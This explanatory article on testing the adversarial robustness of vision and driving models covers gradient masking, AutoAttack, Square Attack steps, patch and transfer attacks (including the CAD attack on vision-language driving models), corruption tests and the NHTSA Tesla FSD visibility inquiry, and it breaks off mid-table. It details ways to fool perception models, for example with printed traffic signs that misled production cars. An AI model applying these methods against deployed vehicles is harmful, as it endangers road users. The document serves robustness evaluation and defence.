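Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack. The attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct images that the attack makes the model mislabel. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 540 of those, robust accuracy is 36% (360 of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 60% (540 of 900).

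Neither number can be interpreted without the budget. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget ε of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attack that can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could really score that well. The type of budget also matters. Some tests limit the square root of the summed squared changes instead of the change in each value, which lets an attack alter a few pixels heavily.

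Driving tests need their own definition of a successful attack, and a loose one can mislead. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planner's driving score falls at all. By that rule, a patch of random colours succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the planner. But the average driving score changed by half a percent or less, so their collision rates are more informative.

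### When the gradient is no use

An attack can fail because its search is poor, so robust accuracy may overstate how robust a model is. A common cause is gradient masking, in which damaging changes exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them.

Rounding alone can cause masking. A classifier turns its category scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it pushes the probability of the top category close to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks with the probability left for the other categories, and once that probability is small enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An attack that uses the gradient's sign then stops changing the image, because the sign of zero is zero.

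In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published defence. The defended model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under a strong form of PGD with a cross-entropy loss. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again, and a wider set of attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 40.2%.

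Gradient masking was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Some contained operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

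One technique attacks classifiers protected by a filter that cleans up the image first but has no usable gradient. The attack runs the real filter in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats the filter as if it had returned the image unchanged, which is nearly true because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps.

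They also describe symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- Random guessing, or an attack without access to the gradients, succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails.
- A much larger budget does not produce more errors.
- An unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.

A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that a test was sound.

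### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a standard remedy. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad step size:

- **PGD with an automatic step size.** The first step is twice ε. At set checkpoints the software halves the step size if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best image so far.
- **The same search with a different loss.** This loss divides the gap between two category scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The attack aims at nine likely wrong categories in turn.
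- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- **Square Attack.** This attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and consults the model up to 5,000 times.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The value of the mixture shows in the results for three CIFAR-10 models, one from Mądry and colleagues and two from defences that Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. The budget was about 8 steps on the 255-step scale:

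| Accuracy | Mądry's model | Pang's model | Xiao's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Under attack, as first reported | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Automatic PGD, second loss | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

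On Mądry's model, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, which supports the conjecture that PGD had already come close to the worst case. On Pang's model, running only the first attack would have given a robust accuracy of nearly 90%, when the true figure was zero. On Xiao's model, the attack that doesn't use gradients fooled the model most often and FAB failed on every image, which is the pattern gradient masking would produce.

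AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that had by then scored more than 120 defences with AutoAttack. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy figure for each defence, which can come from another attack.

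### A loss for a planned path

AutoAttack's losses compare category scores, so they don't directly apply to a planner, which outputs a path. The tester therefore has to decide what makes a path worse and express it as a formula with a gradient. One option is to reuse the training loss, such as the distance from the human driver's path. This requires a recording of that path, and it gives a harmless deviation the same score as a dangerous one of the same size.

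Bouzidi and colleagues instead wrote a loss that rewards bad driving. Its three parts reward continuing straight ahead, drifting sideways and changing speed abruptly, and all three can be computed without a recorded answer. With the same budget and number of steps, this loss caused more collisions than the training loss on all four planners. A tester who used only the training loss would have overestimated the planners' robustness, much as one who uses a poor search overestimates a classifier's.

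A second obstacle comes from the way these planners choose among fixed candidate paths. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the same candidate in first place, so the output doesn't move and the gradient is zero. To get around this, Bouzidi and colleagues compute gradients on a weighted blend of all the candidates:

$$\hat{\tau}=\sum_{v}\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\ell)_v\;\tau^{(v)}$$

Here τ⁽ᵛ⁾ is a candidate path and ℓ is the list of the candidates' scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and β controls how much of the weight goes to the best candidate. If a straight path has a weight of 0.6 and a path ending 2 metres to the left has 0.4, the blend ends 0.8 metres to the left. Raising the second path's score slightly moves the blend further left, so the attack has a gradient it can use. The attack uses the blend only to compute this gradient,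 and the test still scores the single path that the planner selects.

The gradient must also pass back through the software that prepares the images. In this experiment, three cameras each supplied an image of 1600 by 900 pixels. The software cropped the images, joined them side by side and shrank the result to 1024 by 256, so about ten original pixels went into each final one. Backpropagation can handle all of these steps. Cropped-out pixels get a gradient of zero. Each pixel in the smaller image is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so its gradient passes back to them in proportion to their weights. The attack can then change the original camera images. Changing the small image directly would be easier, but the attacker would need much deeper access to the car's software.

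### Patches and changes of viewpoint

A patch attack changes only one area of the image, such as a sticker on the back of a van, but can give that area any colours. A patch that works in one frame may fail in the next if the van is nearer, at a different angle or in shadow.

The standard solution is expectation over transformations, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write p for the pattern on the object, T for a collection of viewing conditions and t(p) for the image that the model receives under one of them. The attack looks for a pattern that does well on average:

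$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\,t(p),\,y)\big]$$

At each step, the software draws a batch of conditions at random, renders the object under each one, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40, with varied distances, rotations and lighting. For the objects they planned to make, they also included camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. They penalised visible change and aimed at a chosen wrong label.

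They then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints:

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Given the chosen label | Given another wrong label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time. Making the attack robust to a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the pattern, which makes the result easier to see. The method also covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

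Bouzidi and colleagues used the same idea for driving. They optimised one patch over many scenes while randomly rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing it. Software pasted the patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle between 5 and 10 metres away, at half the height and width of the box around that vehicle. They call this a physical attack, and the experiment does restrict the attacker to changes that someone could make to a real vehicle. But nobody printed the patch or photographed it from a car, so the experiment leaves out the effects of printing, sunlight and the camera's processing.

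### Altered pixels and printed objects

A digital attack and a printed object can use the same gradients but assume very different attackers:

| | Digital attack | Printed object |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Pixel values between the camera and the model | The surface of something in the scene |
| What the attacker needs | A way into the camera feed or the car's software | A place where the car will see the object |
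| Limit on the change | Up to ε for each pixel value | Any printable colour, on that object only |
| What the change must survive | The software's cropping and resizing | Printing, distance, angle, light and the camera |
| Timing | Can differ in every frame | Fixed before the car arrives |

In the white-box versions described here, both attackers also know the model's weights. A manufacturer can run a test without an intrusion by editing stored images, but a real intruder would have to keep up with live video. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one or two seconds per frame, which would be too slow for a camera that delivers many frames a second.

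Faint digital changes to an image sometimes still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier. A large share still fooled it, although the attack was not designed to withstand printing. The conditions were mild, with normal indoor light and the phone pointing almost straight at the page.

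*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that, in contrast, with a different printer and phone, printing destroyed the changes from both the one-step method and PGD at budgets from 2 to 16 steps, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. A modified attack measured its loss on the photographed prints and passed the gradient back as if printing had changed nothing, much like the technique for filters without gradients. It reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. The same images were weak attacks when given to the classifier as digital files.

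## Does "gradient-free" mean "not adversarial"?

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients, yet it searches for changes that make one particular model fail. A test can therefore be gradient-free and adversarial at once. Whether the tester uses gradients is one question, and whether the tester picks a change because it hurts the model under test is another. People easily run them together, because for the best-known tests the answers are both no (ImageNet-C) or both yes (projected gradient descent, or PGD). The other two combinations also exist:

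| | Tester ignores how this model reacts | Tester picks the change that hurts this model |
|---|---|---|
| **No gradients** | ImageNet-C fog | Square Attack |
| **Gradients** | Transfer attack, with gradients from another model | PGD |

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change to fool a substitute model and never tries it on the target first. Although the attacker wants the target to fail, the finished images are a fixed set that a tester can show to any number of models, much like a set of foggy images. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) similarly distinguishes its benchmark of lens blurs from attacks such as PGD, which optimise the change for a particular model.

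### Attacks that use only the model's answers

A query attack submits altered images to the target model and uses the outputs to choose the next alteration. Some query attacks, such as ZOO, estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which is the slow method described earlier.

*Square Attack* (2019) does without gradients altogether. The version for a limit on each pixel value works like this:

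1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's red, green and blue values up or down by the full budget ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.
3. For each colour, choose at random whether the values in the square sit ε above or ε below their originals.
4. Submit the result to the model. If the loss rises, keep the square. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
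5. Repeat from the second step until the model gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

The earlier four-pixel model had weights of 2, −1, 1 and −3 and gave a picture of a vehicle a score of 0.20. A score below zero means "clear road". Suppose the budget is 0.05, each square covers one pixel, and the random start raises all four values by 0.05, which reduces the score to 0.15. The attack first tries lowering the second pixel, but this raises the score to 0.25, so it discards the change. It then lowers the first pixel, the score drops to −0.05, and the model classifies the picture as clear road. The attack took three queries and didn't require knowing the weights.

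Other query attacks borrow methods from evolutionary computing. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, evolved populations of 500 candidate changes for up to 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the perturbation budget mattered most. Every method almost always failed at 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, while most methods fooled the classifier on the majority of images at 0.1. One method, differential evolution, succeeded in 2.6% of runs at the smaller budget, but with the first change it tried, which was random, so the search did not contribute to those successes.

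They also ran a simpler search many times on the same images, and different random seeds led to different successful changes. A search that gets stuck from one starting point may therefore succeed from another.

### How much do the target's own gradients add?

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, compared attacks with different levels of access on the same defended models. One was a ResNet-50 classifier that its developers had trained on attacked images. With 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4 steps out of 255, the success rates were:

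| Attack | What the attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's gradients and scores | 43.8% |
| Square Attack | The target's scores | 16.1% |
| SignFlip | The target's labels only | 4.3% |
| Ten transfer attacks | Another model's gradients | 1.0% to 2.9% |

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it should do at least as well, but the gap is large. A tester who ran only the transfer attacks would conclude that this model almost never fails within the budget, although a better search makes it fail on more than 40% of images.

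The results for transfer attacks also depend on how closely the substitute resembles the target. One of these attacks, LGV, used an undefended substitute and fooled an undefended ResNet-50 about 90% of the time and the defended ResNet-50 about 3% of the time. Djilani and colleagues then tried adversarially trained substitutes. These raised the GHOST attack's success rate against Swin-L, a strongly defended model, from 0.5% to 8.2%, but made the attacks weaker against an undefended target.

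A model's ranking can also change with the type of attack. One defence, which blends a robust model with an ordinary one, ranked second against AutoAttack but was often easier to fool with transfer attacks than much older defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect this happened because the ordinary model resembled the attackers' substitute models.

### Transfer attacks on models that drive

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), an attack designed for someone who can neither see inside the driving model nor query it. CAD still uses gradients, but it takes them from CLIP, a public model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers so that matching pairs end up close together.

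CAD first has GPT-4o write a false account of the scene. GPT-4o starts from a driving mistake and works backwards to errors in prediction and perception that could have caused it, such as mistaking a red light for green. The attack then adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$0.75\,\big[1-S\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_t(\hat y)\big)\big]+0.05\,L_{\text{scene}}+0.75\,S\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_v(x)\big)$$

Here E_v and E_t are CLIP's image and text encoders, ŷ is the false account, and S measures how similar two encodings are. The first term makes the altered image's encoding more similar to that of the false account. The middle term is meant to flip CLIP's classification of the scene as "a safe driving scenario" or "an unsafe driving scenario". The last term makes the altered image's encoding less similar to that of the original image. The limit on the alteration is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 25 steps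 out of 255, three times the limit in the planner attacks described earlier.

The first three models below answered questions about recorded scenes. LMDrive drove in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, where the attack altered the camera images every 50 frames. Higher scores are better:

| Model | No attack | PGD from a substitute | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.9 | 41.5 | 34.7 |
| DriveLM | 53.6 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
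| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 45.9 | 33.9 |
| LMDrive | 49.3 | 47.5 | 40.0 |

CAD's effect on Dolphins probably depended on the content of the change as well as its size. The one-step gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, but when the researchers transferred it from DriveLM to Dolphins, the score fell only from 44.9 to 44.5. On DriveLM, the same method caused about half the drop that CAD did, so the content of the change mattered less there. The GPT-4o result isn't a pure black-box test, because GPT-4o also wrote the false accounts and helped grade the answers.

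Wang and colleagues also printed patches and fixed them to a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle on an indoor track. Two small robots each attempted three routes three times. They completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them. No run used a patch with a random pattern, so the robots may have been confused by the presence of an unfamiliar printed square rather than by its pattern. The patches also had no perturbation budget.

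Video offers another target, the consistency between frames. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving videos. Their method works in two stages, each with its own substitute model:

- **Spatial stage.** CLIP selects the 60 frames that best match captions of the video, and an object detector finds the vehicles, people and signs in them. PGD then changes only those areas, with a budget of 32 steps out of 255, so that the frames no longer match the captions.
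- **Temporal stage.** The attack makes further changes of up to 16 steps where the detected objects move between frames. It tries to make neighbouring frames look unrelated to a video encoder.

These are the success rates they report for 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, two collections of recorded driving:

| Target | BDD100K, spatial stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial stage | nuScenes, both stages |
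|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

An attack counts as a success here if the model's descriptions before and after it share less than half of their words, whether or not the change would cause a driving error. "A car drives down a wet street" and "The vehicle is moving along a rainy road" share one of their 13 distinct words, so replacing the first with the second would count as a success although both may be true. Bin Jahlan and colleagues report no control with random noise, which would show how often the wording changes without an attack.

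They attribute the gain from the temporal stage to the disruption of motion between frames, but this stage also increases the total change to the frames. On BDD100K, the average similarity between original and altered frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Some of the gain may come from the extra distortion, and separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal similarity. On the same dataset, the temporal stage didn't help against Dolphins, the only one of the three models trained specifically for driving.

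In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. White-box PGD with a budget of 8 steps cut its detection accuracy from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still returned about 71% as many boxes as before, nearly all of them wrong. Changes transferred from other models at the same budget did not produce this pattern. Kang and Baek call them "inert", but this may not mean that transfer failed completely.

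That word is too strong, because they judged the transferred changes by an index equal to the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of detections lost. An index near zero means only that the two percentages were similar, and both can be large. An ordinary detector in the same study scored −3.7 under white-box attack despite losing 99.6% of its detections. The changes transferred to EMS-YOLO scored −13 or lower, so unless accuracy improved, they removed at least 13% of its detections. The experiment shows that this unusual failure, with many confident but wrong boxes, appeared only when the attacker had the detector's own gradients, but it does not show that the transferred changes were harmless.

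### Using gradients to find a bad lens

A gradient-based search can also cover changes that a camera might produce by itself. Every lens bends light slightly wrongly, and each design blurs images in its own way. Optical engineers describe the error as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, which include defocus, astigmatism and coma, a flaw that gives points of light a tail. A short list of coefficients a, one for each shape, determines the blur pattern h_a that the lens applies to an image.

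A conventional corruption test fixes these coefficients in advance. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), for instance, built a benchmark from the blurs of 100 real lenses. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* introduces a method called Adverse Lens Corruption, which uses gradient descent to find the coefficients that do the most harm. In outline, it looks for

$$\max_{a\in A}\;L(\theta,\;x*h_a,\;y)$$

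where * means applying the blur to the image and A is the set of permitted lenses. Backpropagation gives the gradient for each pixel, and the chain rule converts those into gradients for the coefficients.

This method belongs with PGD in the table at the start, since it uses the model's gradients to choose a blur that worsens that model's performance. It resembles a corruption test only in the kind of change it can make to an image. PGD can set each of 150,528 pixel values separately, whereas this search can only adjust the coefficients that describe a lens's optical flaws, so the result has to look like a photograph taken through a lens. An engineer can then read the coefficients to see which flaw worsens the model's performance most.

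The answer is only as realistic as the limits on A. Manufacturers test finished cameras for these flaws and scrap those outside specified limits, as Müller and colleagues note. The same limits would make a natural budget. Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues (2026) take up that question in *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances*.

A test that works through optics can still be unrealistic. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) put a device inside a camera to alter the light before it reached the sensor, and used gradients to choose the device's settings. They confirmed that the patterns it produced were completely different from ordinary defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration, so no normal lens fault would reproduce them.

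A limit on pixel changes can't separate plausible damage from changes that alter what the picture shows. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* with a photograph of rose hips. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each shift at least one pixel value by 240 out of 255, but the fruit remains recognisable. Another change of the same size turns the picture into something else. They propose instead limiting how far a change moves an image towards training images of other categories, and they adapted AutoAttack to search within this limit. The new limit allows heavy blur and noise but excludes changes that would make a different answer correct.

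### Picking the worst of several corruptions

A tester can also make an ordinary corruption test adversarial without using gradients. For each image, the tester draws k random fog settings, runs the model on the image under each one and records only the worst result. This is an ordinary corruption test when k is 1, but as k grows it becomes a crude search for the fog setting the model handles worst.

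A gradient matters less when there are few settings to search. If software controls only the density and brightness of fog, trying 20 values of each takes 400 runs and covers the range fairly well. The same grid over 150,528 pixel values would be impossible, so pixel attacks need either gradients or clever guessing.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared three ways of choosing synthetic weather, though for training models and not for testing them. They used a generator that had learned from real examples how snow and rain look on traffic signs, with a list of numbers controlling each effect. The table shows the accuracy of the trained classifiers on the test collection's strongest snow and rain:

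| How the training weather was chosen | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| 10 gradient steps through the generator's settings | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Choosing harder examples made no real difference for snow. For rain, the gradient search helped in both comparisons. In the second, where the models trained on milder weather, accuracy in the strongest rain was 70.2% with the gradient search and 66.1% with random draws, a statistically significant difference. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues still recommend single random draws for mild weather, because they take far less computing time. The results don't show how many failures each method would find in a finished model.

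### From the worst case to the size of the failing share

Suppose a model fails on a certain image in 1% of fog settings. One random draw has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the worst of 100 draws reveals it with a probability of 63%:

| Number of draws | Finds a failure if 1% of settings fail | Finds a failure if 0.1% of settings fail |
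|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A worst-of-k score therefore means little unless the tester reports k. The same model could appear to fail on 1% of images or on nearly all of them, depending on how many samples the tester drew for each image.

Probabilistic robustness avoids this by asking how large the failing share is. For an image x with right answer y, and corruptions c drawn from a collection C, the failing share is

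$$p(x)=\mathbb{P}_{c\sim C}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)$$

The tester sets an acceptable failure rate, such as 2%, and counts the images that exceed it. Zhang and colleagues' PRBench does this for small random pixel changes, but the same calculation works for fog settings.

Two invented models show how it differs from the other measures. Model A fails on every image in 1% of fog settings. Model B fails on one image in ten, in 10% of fog settings, and never fails on the other images.

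| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over random fog | 1% | 1% |
| Images with a failure in 100 draws | 63% | 10% |
| Images with a failing share above 2% | 0% | 10% |

The average doesn't distinguish the models. A looks much worse when judged by the worst of 100 draws, while B looks worse under the 2% threshold. In a car, A would fail rarely but could do so anywhere, and B would have persistent trouble with fog in certain scenes. An engineer could collect more training data for B's difficult scenes, but A has no such obvious set of scenes to target.

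Estimating a small failing share takes many draws. If a model is right on all 299 independent draws, the tester can be 95% confident that the failing share for that image is below 1%. Showing that it's below one in a million takes about three million draws without an error. Like an average score, the share also depends on how often the tester draws each setting.

### Which name fits which test?

"Gradient-free" describes only how the tester searched, or that there was no search at all. "Black-box" is no clearer, since CAD is a black-box attack that runs on gradients from CLIP. The following names keep the differences visible:

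| What the tester did | Suitable name |
|---|---|
| Applied corruptions from a fixed recipe | Corruption test |
| Kept the worst of k random corruptions for each image | Worst-of-k corruption test, with k stated |
| Searched weather or lens settings for the most harmful | Adversarial corruption search, with or without gradients |
| Used the target's answers to choose pixel changes | Query attack |
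| Computed changes on another model | Transfer attack |
| Used the target's own gradients to choose pixel changes | White-box attack |
| Estimated how often random changes cause failure | Probabilistic robustness test |

Published work doesn't always follow this usage. Muthukumar and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as any change that leaves the right answer intact but makes the model wrong, however the tester found it. Under that definition, a randomly drawn patch of fog is adversarial if a detector misses a van in it. The definition suits a mathematical study of which changes a model should withstand, but to interpret a failure rate, readers also need to know how the tester chose the changes. A 5% failure rate in random fog estimates how often that fog causes errors, while a 5% failure rate after a search is the share of images on which the search found at least one error.

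## Why are corruption tests considered more realistic for driving cameras, and does the argument hold?

Testers often prefer corruptions to adversarial attacks for driving cameras because rain, fog and sun glare occur in routine driving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give this reason for leaving gradient-based attacks out of their experiments on Alpamayo R1, writing that attacks such as PGD "remain largely confined to academic settings". They also argue that the safety standard ISO 21448 and US government guidelines mandate robustness to conditions in the operational design domain, and that corruptions that follow a fixed recipe make a benchmark reproducible.

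Another common reason is that an outsider has neither the model's weights nor any control over the pixels that travel from the camera to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intruders. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients and its operators don't let outsiders query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

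The evidence supports the point about frequency and part of the point about access. The points about standards and reproducibility are much weaker.

This evidence concerns real driving conditions, which a corruption test only imitates. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, for example, represent sun glare by multiplying every pixel value by 1.6. If a dark van has a value of 40 and the road behind it 60, they become 64 and 96, and the van stands out more than before. In a real camera, light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and adds to the pixel values. If it adds 100, the van and the road become 140 and 160, and the van fades into a bright background. Evidence that glare is common is therefore a reason to test cameras in glare, but it supports a synthetic test only to the extent that the test imitates glare well.

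### How often does poor visibility cause trouble?

The most detailed public evidence comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs constant human supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

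On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The new document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and reports nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Investigators also planned to analyse six recent, possibly related incidents.

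In the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

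In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", which is close to the wording of the realism argument. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA extended their deadline from 12 August to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

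These documents show that natural loss of visibility plays a part in real crashes of a camera-based system, but not how often. A useful crash rate would divide the crashes by the miles that FSD drove in poor visibility. Dividing the nine crashes by the 3.2 million vehicles is no substitute, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD, and fewer still use it in fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

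NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, and so fails to warn the driver in time. This is narrower than poor driving in fog. A corruption test that measures only the error in the planned path would miss it, because two cars could plan equally bad paths and only one might warn its driver. To test for the alleged defect, an engineer would run the warning software on clear and degraded images and count missed and false warnings. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests this kind of count for two versions of the software, along with the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust.

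### Has anyone attacked a car in traffic?

There is no comparable record for adversarial attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. The search found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients. Later studies of attacks on cars, several of which appear below, are all experiments, and none reports a malicious attack on a car in ordinary traffic.

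Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that scammers have used for decades. Natural variation and simple deception caused far more trouble than optimised attacks. This fits the realism argument, although scammers have different motives and tools from people who might interfere with cars.

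The search could have missed real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving the absence of attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a nearly impossible proof, and they concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to show it. A crash caused by a printed pattern could look like an ordinary failure to see a vehicle or a sign. If a manufacturer's records don't reliably show which crashes happened in fog, which is visible on video, they are even less likely to show that an odd-looking poster caused a crash.

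Even with these limits, the claim that cameras meet corruptions more often than attacks holds for now. Poor visibility has contributed to known crashes, and nobody has documented a malicious adversarial attack on a car in traffic. Weather corruptions are therefore the better starting point for estimating how often a camera will fail next winter.

### What can an outsider change?

Attackers can get around both obstacles in the access argument. They can use a transfer attack, crafted on another model, if they don't have the target's weights, and a printed object if they can't control the pixels directly.

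The model weights in production cars are usually secret, but NVIDIA has released those of Alpamayo R1 for anyone to download. Lack of access therefore can't explain why a tester would leave gradient-based attacks out of a study of that model.

Access to the pixels is a more serious obstacle for standard PGD, because an intruder would have to alter the live camera feed. An intruder with that much control would have little reason to keep the changes faint, since nobody inspects the feed while the car is moving. They could replace the picture entirely or, with access to the right systems, interfere with the steering. A limit of 8 steps out of 255 is useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but a real attacker would be unlikely to keep to it.

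A printed object is much easier to use, and researchers have tried several on production cars.

### Printed signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, which supplies electronics to car manufacturers, tested a production car's sign-recognition system without access to its weights, design or camera feed. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs, then used those classifiers to design altered signs. For example, a 50 km/h sign might carry faint grey marks, resembling dirt or sun damage, meant to make a classifier read it as 100.

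They expected fewer than 5% of these designs to work on the car, and full-size signs are expensive to print, so they first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed the screen from different angles, at distances of 7 to 15 metres. They then ran a different classifier on the photographs. They kept roughly 100 designs that fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it correctly classified the normal sign, and picked a smaller set by hand for printing.

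On a test track in the Negev desert, the car passed the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours of changing daylight. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some made the car report the wrong speed limit. Others froze the recognition system for about a minute, and the researchers counted this unexpected effect as a success too. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it.

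The 40% figure applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it greatly overstates how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. That hardly matters to an attacker, who can also select signs and needs only one that works. The experiment covered one car from 2019 or earlier, on a closed track, and tested what the car recognised, not whether it crashed.

### Four cars and thirty set-ups

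A larger measurement shows how unreliable such attacks can be. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it. They designed the stickers on two publicly available types of detector and tried each resulting sign three times on every car that could read it:

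| Car and function | Attack set-ups tried | Set-ups that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | 6 | 0 |
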